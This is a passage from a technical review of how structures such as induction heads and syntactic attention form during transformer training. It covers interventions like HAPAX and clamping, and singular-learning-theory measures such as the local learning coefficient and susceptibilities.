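This design keeps the training text and objective the same, but the change is not specific to induction. Every head can use two adjacent tokens to decide where to attend, which could help with other tasks, such as telling the "York" in "New York" from the English city. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the change made less difference. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. Larger models could also have other mechanisms or replace this one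 later in training.

### Penalising syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues also intervened in the other direction. They studied BERT, a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "birds build ugly nests", one head might attend from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "build". They call this syntactic attention structure. This is a looser claim than the one made about the induction circuit, because it describes what a group of heads attend to without specifying the steps of an algorithm.

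They measured the structure by how accurately the heads' attention picks out grammatically related words. In three runs with different random seeds, this accuracy jumped at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the models began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher score than the ungrammatical one. This order is expected if grammatical ability depends on the structure. But across seeds, models with more of the structure were not better at language tasks, which gave the researchers reason to doubt that it mattered.

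To find out, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\ \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on $x_i$ (as "ugly" depends on "nests"), and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between related words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical relations. After 100,000 steps, the average results over three seeds were as follows (GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model):

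| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the penalty lasted throughout training, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the later jump in grammatical ability clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that this attention structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, and Biderman and colleagues cite the experiment as confirmation that the structure caused the breakthrough.

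The scores support a weaker conclusion. Guessing would get half of the BLiMP items right, so the penalised models kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over chance. Chen and colleagues say the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Rewarding the structure also helped less than one might expect if grammar depended on it. It lowered the loss early in training, but by 100,000 steps the BLiMP score was no higher than normal and the other two measures were much worse.

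All four conditions use the same architecture and text. But the penalty discourages all attention between grammatically related words, whatever its purpose. For example, "ugly" helps to predict "nests" through its meaning as well as its grammar. The penalised models were also worse on every measure, so some of the fall in BLiMP may be due to general damage. Researchers could estimate how much by penalising attention to words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated.

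A temporary penalty could either hasten syntactic attention or block it for good, depending on when the penalty ended. With the penalty on, the loss fell sharply at around step 6,000, which the researchers attribute to an alternative strategy that uses the whole sentence with little regard to which words are close together. If they lifted the penalty well before that point, syntactic attention appeared sooner and rose higher than in normal training, although the benefit to the model was no longer significant after longer training. If they lifted it later, the jump in syntactic attention never came. Models did worst when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was forming. An experiment with only one stopping time could therefore easily suggest the wrong relationship between a structure and a behaviour.

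### Clamping parts of the circuit

A penalty only discourages a pattern, but in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues controlled the parts of the circuit directly. They wrote software that can clamp any activation (hold it at a chosen value) at every step of training. Optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch chosen neurons on or off, inspired the method. An experimenter can hold one part of a circuit fixed and watch how the rest learns, much as Zucchet and colleagues did when they forced a new model to use attention patterns saved from an earlier one.

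The models had two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the same characters. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorising each character's label would not work. At first the model learned only to guess between the two labels in the input, which gave an accuracy of about 50%. Then its loss fell abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99%, as second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label.

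All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. In the finished model, removing any one of them made almost no difference, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy to about 98%. Accuracy was also about 98% when the researchers kept only Head 3 and removed the other seven. Head 3 could do almost the whole task alone, but removing it had little effect because the other seven together could do almost the whole task too. The heads' contributions add up to far more than the task requires.

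Singh and colleagues then tested whether the model needed so many heads to learn. They trained it again from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model. The extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it, which no one could have discovered by ablating the finished model.

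The heads also affect each other's development. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and appeared first in the full model. Head 1 was among the slowest alone but appeared second in the full model, and Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3 helped it develop. The order in which heads appear in the full model is therefore not a reliable guide to how easy each one is to learn alone.

They clamped other sets of activations to identify three parts of the circuit that each develop smoothly, and they argue that the interaction between these parts produces the abrupt change. One part copies the chosen label to the output, which most earlier researchers had assumed was easy to learn. Barez and colleagues describe the result slightly differently, attributing the jump to the combined effect of many heads that each change gradually. That can't be the whole explanation, because models with a single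 active head in the second layer also had a sudden transition. On either account, a researcher who sees only gradual change in each component may still have found the right ones.

Clamping keeps the data, the objective and the starting weights the same. But it changes what the remaining parts learn from, since they receive the errors the missing heads would otherwise have corrected. It also reduces the model's capacity, which could account for some of the delay. And the model can succeed at this task only by using the context, whereas a language model can improve in many other ways without an induction circuit.

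### Removing the reward for copying

Because so many heads can become induction heads, the circuit is hard to block. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried several direct methods on language models. They first added the heads' prefix-matching scores to the loss as a penalty. When they computed the scores on random sequences, the prefix-matching pattern disappeared there but remained on ordinary text. When they computed them on the training text, the scores fell everywhere, but the model still copied because its heads had learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. Resetting any head whose score passed 0.3 also failed, because a 160-million-parameter model then formed three times as many induction heads as usual.

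When training penalises a score, a low score is therefore poor evidence that the network has lost the function. The same doubt applies to syntactic attention, because Chen and colleagues penalised an attention pattern and then used attention patterns to check for the structure.

Şahin and colleagues therefore left the heads alone and changed the incentive to build them. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads the same text as usual, but some of its predictions no longer count towards the loss. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the set of positions to leave out is

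$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : \text{there is an } i \text{ with } 1 < i < j \text{ and } (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \,\}$$

and the loss is the average over the set $\mathcal{U}$ of all the other positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A prediction does not count if the predicted token and the one before it have already appeared as an adjacent pair in the context. In A B C A B, the final B does not count because "A B" appeared earlier. The second A does count because "C A" had not appeared before, so an induction head could not have predicted it.

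This rule removes the reward for copying and also trains the model to avoid it. Suppose a text says "Mrs Dursley" twice and then "Mrs Potter", with each word a single token. The second "Dursley" doesn't count toward the loss, so the model gains nothing by predicting it from the first. "Potter" does count, so a model that copies "Dursley" there is penalized. At every position that counts, any token that followed an earlier copy of the current token is a wrong prediction. This penalty affects how we should read several of the HAPAX results.

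### What happened to copying

The main experiment compared two one-billion-parameter models, one trained normally and one with HAPAX. Both used Pythia's settings and random seed and processed 41.7 billion tokens, but HAPAX left 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%) out of the loss. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, ten times as often as during most of Pythia's training.

A model could copy less simply because it has fewer predictions to learn from. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of positions in each context, but chose them at random. They then tested all three on sequences of 25 random tokens that repeat. At step 5,000, the results were:

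| Training | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random positions left out | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Losing almost a third of the predictions made hardly any difference, so the effect of HAPAX must come from which predictions it leaves out. The syntactic attention experiment needs this kind of control. The two sets of predictions still differ in other ways, though. Repeated pairs include many common phrases as well as names and quotations, so HAPAX also gives the model less practice with ordinary word sequences. The loss is also averaged over only the remaining positions, which gives each about 1.5 times its usual weight. A HAPAX model therefore gets more training than usual on predictions that copying cannot help with.

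In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads suddenly reached prefix-matching scores above 80%. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 80%, and the scores rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. Many of the HAPAX heads that still attended to the right token did not copy it. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. We would expect this from training that penalises copying.

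### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might underlie in-context learning in general, including tasks that need more than literal copying. Şahin and colleagues tested this with 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model must infer a rule from examples and produce a new answer. For instance, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Each prompt gave five examples.

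In some of these tasks there are only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance and a model can score well by copying it. The researchers therefore ran every task twice, the second time with examples chosen so that none had the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy at the end of training, in per cent:

| Type of task (number) | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
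|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering questions about passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

HAPAX and the normal model perform about equally overall when the examples may include the correct answer. When the examples exclude it, HAPAX is clearly ahead, doing better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference is statistically significant. HAPAX does worse on almost all tasks whose answer the model must take from the prompt. When asked to give the first of five words, it is right 17% of the time, compared with 96% for the normal model.

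HAPAX's lead when the examples exclude the correct answer is partly an effect of the test, which then favours a model that avoids copying. One task is to label a text as positive or negative. If the correct label is "positive", all five examples in this version are labelled "negative". The normal model copies them and gets only 2.7% right. The HAPAX model, which has learned not to repeat what followed the same token before, gets 36.8%. Its score falls to 17.4% in the version where the correct label may appear among the examples, which favours a model that copies. A model that understood the task should not do worse when the prompt contains the right answer.

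The tasks on word forms and translation avoid this problem because their answers rarely appear in the examples. Each model scored almost the same in both versions, and the HAPAX model did at least as well as the normal one. For example, it put verbs into the past tense correctly 78% of the time, compared with 55% for the normal model. These results are the best evidence that a model can learn abstractive tasks with far weaker copying. They are weaker evidence that induction heads interfere with such learning, since the extra weight on unrepeated tokens could also explain the higher scores. The translation scores are too low to add much evidence for either claim.

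The timing also counts against a close link. In two more pairs of runs, the normal models went through the usual copying transition, and their token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600 (about 3.4 billion tokens). But their accuracy on abstractive tasks, with the answer excluded, stayed below 3% until step 3,000. It then rose at about the same time as in the HAPAX models, which had no such transition.

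### What the token-loss difference measures

Şahin and colleagues also question the token-loss difference, the score that Olsson and colleagues used for in-context learning. During normal training, it rose suddenly, as in earlier work. Under HAPAX, it fell as training continued and eventually became negative in the further runs, meaning that predictions were worse late in a passage than near the start. Yet the HAPAX models did abstractive tasks about as well as the normal models, so the falling score did not mean that they had lost the ability to learn from context.

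This is because repeated pairs make up almost a third of the text, so copying has a large effect on the average loss. To remove this effect, the researchers recomputed the score on samples in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these samples, the normal model's score no longer rose suddenly and was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's.

This limits what the smeared-key experiment can show, because Olsson and colleagues measured its outcome with the token-loss difference over all tokens. Their result is still good evidence that the gain from repeated text comes earlier when the circuit is easier to build, but it isn't evidence about abstractive tasks, which they did not measure in that experiment. HAPAX does not contradict their findings about the score, since induction heads may well produce most of that gain. It does count against the further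 suggestion that the same transition marks the start of in-context learning in general.

### How completely HAPAX blocks the circuit

HAPAX weakens the induction circuit but doesn't remove it. By the end of training, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than in the normal model. The circuit may survive partly because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. Once these heads exist, later heads can use their output.

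Şahin and colleagues tested this idea by taking the output of layer 4 from the normal model at step 5,000, when that layer already had previous-token heads, and inserting it into the same model with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of normal training. Random starting weights may therefore help determine which heads become induction heads. But 0.122 is far below 80%, so this does not explain how one HAPAX head reached that level.

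The remaining circuit might be enough to support abstractive learning, which a stricter version of HAPAX partly tests. Tokens such as "National" with and without a leading space are distinct but have similar embeddings, so a model could still learn to copy from near matches. The stricter version also leaves out positions with these near matches, which removes 52.5% of all predictions, and it lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89%.

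This time abstractive performance fell. Average accuracy was 10.9%, compared with 20.6% for normal training, or 12.8% compared with 15.1% with the answer excluded. Some abilities barely changed, including naming capital cities (29.1% compared with 29.6%). The researchers say that such heavy masking probably removes useful training signal unrelated to copying. That is plausible, but the random-masking control was matched to the milder version of HAPAX, so it can't show how much of this loss comes from having fewer predictions to learn from. The drop could also mean that abstractive learning needs some minimum amount of induction, which the milder version left in place.

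The evidence on other runs and larger models is limited but consistent. The main results come from one seed for each type of training. Two further seeds gave similar patterns, although they ran on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. Results were also similar for two 2.8-billion-parameter models trained on 52.4 billion tokens, with HAPAX scoring 25.2% on the abstractive tasks and normal training 23.0%. These models are small by current standards, and Şahin and colleagues say that abstractive tasks requiring more complex reasoning may develop differently. The random-masking run stopped at step 5,000, so it covers the period when copying appears but not the final scores on abstractive tasks.

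HAPAX changes the data's effect on training without choosing which heads may form. Other researchers have taken the same approach by patterning, which reweights tokens to steer a chosen structure, and by retraining on examples selected with influence functions. In all such experiments, the altered model may end up with a different mechanism from the normal one, and there is some sign of this in HAPAX. When Şahin and colleagues ablated the two strongest previous-token heads in the finished normal model, its accuracy fell almost to zero, while ablating such heads did less damage in the HAPAX model. The normal model seems to rely heavily on a part of the induction circuit that matters less in a model trained to avoid copying. However, previous-token heads have other uses, so this ablation does not show whether the normal model also needs its induction heads for abstractive tasks.

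## Measuring the loss landscape to find when structure forms

Most of the measurements so far work only for a mechanism that someone has already described. For example, researchers can use a prefix-matching score to follow induction heads through training because they already knew what such heads attend to. Another approach is to look for the times when any structure forms by measuring how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. It is based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. Researchers at the organisation Timaeus have done much of the work applying it to transformers.

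### Why many weight settings compute the same function

A neural network can produce exactly the same outputs from many different weight settings. For example, swapping two attention heads in a layer doesn't change the outputs. Some neurons pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into zero, and doubling the weights into such a neuron while halving the weights out of it doesn't change the outputs either. Classical statistics usually assumes that different parameters give different models. Statisticians call a model singular if it breaks this assumption.

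A very small singular model predicts $y = w_1 w_2 x$. If the correct answer is always zero, the loss is proportional to $(w_1w_2)^2$, so it is zero whenever either weight is zero. These zero-loss settings form a cross in the plane of the two weights. The ordinary model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has zero loss only when both weights are zero.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this freedom around a particular solution $w^*$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. For small $\epsilon$,

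$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number with much less effect. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the permitted loss multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. With a single weight, the calculation is easy:

| Loss near the best weight | Length of the range within $\epsilon$ | Share left after halving $\epsilon$ | LLC |
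|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 71% | 1/2 |
| $100w^2$ | $0.2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 71% | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 84% | 1/4 |
| 0 (the weight is unused) | all nearby values | 100% | 0 |

The LLC is the same for $w^2$ and $100w^2$, so it does not measure how steep the valley is. When weights affect the loss independently, their contributions to the LLC add. The ordinary two-weight model therefore has an LLC of 1, but the model that multiplies its weights has an LLC of 1/2, even though it uses both. Twice the LLC is roughly the number of parameters that the loss constrains.

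### The trade-off between loss and LLC

Bayesian learning does not pick one weight setting. It gives every setting a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive, and the result is the posterior. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution depends on its free energy, which Watanabe showed is approximately

$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n$$

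where $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ examples. The region with the lowest free energy has nearly all the probability. A solution with a low LLC can therefore win despite a higher loss, but only while there are few examples, because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. One solution represents five of the inputs, with a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. Another represents all six, with a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. With 100 examples, their free energies are 39.1 and 44.0, so the five-input solution is more probable. With 1,000 examples, they are 117.1 and 106.9, so the six-input solution is more probable. The free energy formula gives a switch at about 445 examples, but it omits smaller terms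 that could change that number. As examples are added, the posterior shifts abruptly from one solution to the other without any abrupt change in the data.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead use an estimator from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023):

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

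The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over weight settings near $w^*$, which a sampler draws with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and $\gamma$ controls how tightly it stays near $w^*$. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at the checkpoint's weights. At each step it moves them to reduce the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. If the loss hardly constrains the weights, the noise can move them a long way without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. For one weight with loss $w^2$ and no pull towards $w^*$, the average loss is exactly $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2. For $w^4$ the estimate is 1/4, and both values agree with the table.

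### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. This took about 200 hours on one GPU. They split training into stages wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, and then looked for what had changed in each stage:

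| Stage | Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop, and the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop, and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change |

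The parts of the induction circuit appear in the order that the circuit explanation predicts. The heads that later form the circuit begin to read from and write to shared directions in the residual stream during LM2, before the circuit can be detected in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. A timing test that used only attention scores would therefore date the circuit's start too late.

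The researchers trained a second transformer to do linear regression on examples in its input. Late in training it kept improving on typical inputs while its LLC fell sharply. Many weights in its normalisation layers had gone to zero, which made the output insensitive to other weights. The model had also become worse on unusually large inputs. The ordinary loss did not reveal these changes. Standard measures of curvature did not show clear stage boundaries in this model either.

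The LLC contains no information about attention patterns, so the researchers could not have placed the boundaries to suit the induction circuit. But they then tried a range of measurements to see what had changed between the boundaries, and a network changes in many ways over several thousand steps, so they were likely to find something. They found nothing notable in the last stage of either model, which counts slightly in their favour, though networks also tend to change less late in training. Their title uses the word "drives", but they say that a causal link between the LLC and internal structure remains to be established.

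The stages where the LLC falls are also harder for the theory to explain. In the usual transition, as in the six-input example, the loss falls and the LLC rises. Lowering the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these stages is an open problem.

### Measuring one head at a time

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore refined it by letting the sampler move only one head's weights and by measuring the loss on different kinds of text.

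They applied this to the 16 heads of the same language model. The heads' curves were similar at first but diverged during training. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched types of head that the researchers had identified from behaviour. Besides the previous-token and induction heads, one head attends to the current token. The rest were multigram heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens, often three or four long and sometimes with gaps. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more of these sequences had higher LLCs, and heads with simple algorithms had lower ones.

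Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from their final values alone, so here the training history adds information that a single checkpoint lacks. But the groups are small, since the model has only two induction heads and two previous-token heads.

The two induction heads finished with nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. The researchers predicted from this that the head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, those predictions involved more punctuation and special characters.

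Their most interesting result is a circuit that nobody had described. They measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. These LLCs began to fall relative to those on ordinary text during LM3, especially in the first layer's multigram heads. This was surprising because ablation showed that those heads helped predict multigrams throughout training. The researchers suggested that the heads had stopped predicting simple multigrams themselves and started passing information to multigram heads in the second layer.

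Other methods supported this. At step 8,500, ablating one first-layer head harmed one set of sequences, but by the end of training it mainly harmed bracket matching, which a second-layer head also specialises in. Path patching showed that the second-layer head began to depend on first-layer multigram heads for nested brackets at about the expected time, but hardly depended on them for non-nested brackets by the end of training. Measures of how much the second layer's multigram heads read from those in the first layer also rose together during LM4. Here the LLC curves helped show where to look, and the ablations and patching provided most of the evidence for the circuit.

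### Susceptibilities

If a circuit forms because of certain patterns in the data, changing how common those patterns are should affect it. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure this with susceptibilities, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to something like a magnetic field. They mix a small proportion $h$ of other text into the training distribution and ask how the average of some quantity $\phi$ over the posterior would change:

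$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle_h}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\,\Delta L)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss on the other text minus the loss on the original text. The second equality makes the method practical because researchers don't have to retrain the network. They sample weight settings around the existing checkpoint and calculate how $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ vary together. They can reuse the same samples for any change to the data, including extra weight on a single token. If $\phi$ is the loss on a test example, this gives a form of influence function. Baker and colleagues instead set $\phi$ to the rise in loss when only one head's weights change, so that $\chi$ describes part of the network.

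After each head's average is subtracted, a negative value for a token means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to make that token less likely, so the head is probably helping to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head is suppressing the token.

For the same 3-million-parameter model, the researchers made a table with a row for each token in a large sample and a column for each head in a layer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation. The main component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and it was nearly uniform across heads. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. It also contrasted repeated token pairs with the ends of words. This component distinguished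 the induction circuit in all four training runs they examined.

This agrees well with earlier work on which heads belong together, although the researchers could recognise the component only because that work existed. A susceptibility also describes the network at a single checkpoint. To learn whether the data it points to built the circuit, researchers have to change the data and train the network again.

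### Steering the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, do this by running the calculation in reverse. If $\mu$ is a list of quantities that describe the network's structure and $h$ is a list of changes to the data, then for small changes

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh_{\text{opt}} = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where $\chi$ is now the table of susceptibilities. The matrix $\chi^\dagger$, its pseudo-inverse, gives the smallest change to the data that should produce the desired change in structure. When the target is one principal component, the answer is simple: change each token's weight in proportion to its score on that component.

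The researchers gave each token in their training set a score on the induction component. Strongly negative scores mark repeated pairs, and they multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. For each multiplier they trained four models:

- With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form.
- With the normal weight, the models usually had one induction head and sometimes two.
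- With a weight of 2 or 4, the heads formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. At 4, there were often three of them.

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. The models with a weight of 0 ended with the highest loss on ordinary text. In one run of each type, the loss curves for weights 0 and 2 diverged from the normal curve around the time the circuit usually forms.

This is strong evidence that the induction circuit depends on repeated text, but weaker evidence for singular learning theory, because almost any account of training predicts that extra practice with repeated text will produce induction heads sooner. HAPAX also weakened the circuit by leaving out repeated pairs, which it found with a simple rule, whereas Wang and Murfet needed about 7.7 billion passes through the model to score their tokens, roughly 500 times the compute used to train it. Their intervention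 was also less precise than the equation suggests, since removing the weight on these tokens changed how heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

### Choosing between two algorithms

A harder test is to steer a network towards one of two algorithms that do equally well on its training data. Wang and Murfet took their task from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. A transformer reads a string of brackets and must output true or false. Two rules give the right answer on every training example:

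- Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nested also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which Equal-Count accepts and Nested rejects. A model's outputs on those strings show which rule it has learned.

Li and colleagues trained 270 models with different depths, numbers of heads, weight decay and random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the kind they had trained on, but on the omitted strings most fell into distinct groups, with some following Equal-Count and others Nested. A few one-layer models trained without weight decay judged the omitted strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have been using this heuristic on strings like those in training, because it is often wrong there. Some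 models that ended up with Equal-Count had passed through a similar phase, so Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is a circuit left over from early training.

They also found heads whose attention tracked the places where a string breaks the Nested rule. Models with such heads on ordinary strings usually followed Nested on the omitted ones. But when the researchers replaced all attention with uniform attention, models with heads that consistently attended to the violations followed Nested less well, while models with heads whose focus depends on whether the final bracket is a violation followed it better. An internal pattern can therefore predict which algorithm a model has learned while making the model follow that algorithm less well. The replacement lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so testing it only on those strings would have missed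 most of this effect.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so their losses are equal and the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet tried to change the balance by adding strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other. They measured susceptibilities in 30 of Li and colleagues' models and compared the models that followed each rule most closely. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))((((", have two more brackets of one kind than the other and tend to go wrong near the start. Both rules reject both kinds.

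They then replaced some of the training strings with strings of one kind and trained 100 new models on each dataset:

| Strings added | Predicted effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Omitted strings rejected after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.0% |
| Almost nested | Raises it for Nested | Raised it for Nested, with little change for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| Almost equal | Raises it for Equal-Count | Lowered it for both, especially Nested | 49.7% |

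Adding almost-nested strings made every model learn Equal-Count. Adding almost-equal strings moved the models towards Nested, as intended, but the LLCs did not change as predicted. The difference between the LLCs still shifted in Nested's favour, so the result is consistent with the free-energy account. The prediction failed at the step from susceptibilities to LLCs, perhaps because the equation holds only for very small changes and these were large.

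The result is impressive because neither the old nor the new training strings distinguish the two rules. But the almost-nested strings may have a simpler explanation. They look correct until the last two brackets, so a model that checks nesting has to detect an error at the very end, while a model that counts has no special difficulty. Someone might have thought of these strings without measuring any LLCs, so strings chosen by hand would make a useful comparison.

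### Whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but researchers train networks by gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues for using the theory in AI alignment. It concedes that gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable weights, but calls the theory a useful guide in practice. Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence as a hypothesis and count their retraining results as evidence for it.

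Other replies are theoretical. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models the late stages of gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, the distribution of the weights ends up close to the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which regions training can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that a noisy form of gradient descent drifts towards more singular regions. But it also points out that Watanabe's results concern the average loss over all possible data as the sample grows, whereas a network trains on a fixed sample.

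The LLC is a property of the loss around a checkpoint, so a change in it is informative however the network reached that checkpoint. But the claim that training will favour whichever algorithm has the lower LLC only holds if gradient descent behaves somewhat like Bayesian learning. The bracket experiment tests that claim, but only in tiny networks and with two changes to the data.

### How far to trust the estimates

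The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but most checkpoints are not at one. The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimate for one trained model changed log-linearly with the strength of the pull towards $w^*$. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats that pull as setting the scale of the measurement, so researchers need to try several settings to see which features of a curve persist. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work at the end of training can make the sampler diverge at earlier checkpoints.

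Wang and colleagues reply that they cannot guarantee the estimated values but have reason to believe their order, so that a head with a higher estimate has a higher LLC. Tests on deep linear networks, whose true LLCs are known mathematically, give this some support. In *From Global to Local* (2025), SGLD estimated the LLC much more accurately for ordinary solutions than for those with more freedom, where its estimates were too low. This error would exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of solution but preserve their order. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which studies how a training example's influence changes during training, used deep linear networks to choose its sampler settings. Neither check shows that the estimates are right for a transformer. For susceptibilities, Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as their method's main limitation.

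Another concern is that researchers have mostly explained changes in the LLC by matching them to events they already knew about, such as the formation of induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the LLC can reveal a change before anyone understands the mechanism, though someone still has to interpret the change. The multigram circuit is the best support for this reply, because the researchers found it by following the curves and had not set out to confirm it.

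### Larger models

Nearly all this evidence comes from networks with a few million parameters or fewer. Wang and Murfet expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models grow, because training compute rises roughly with the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of components rises linearly.

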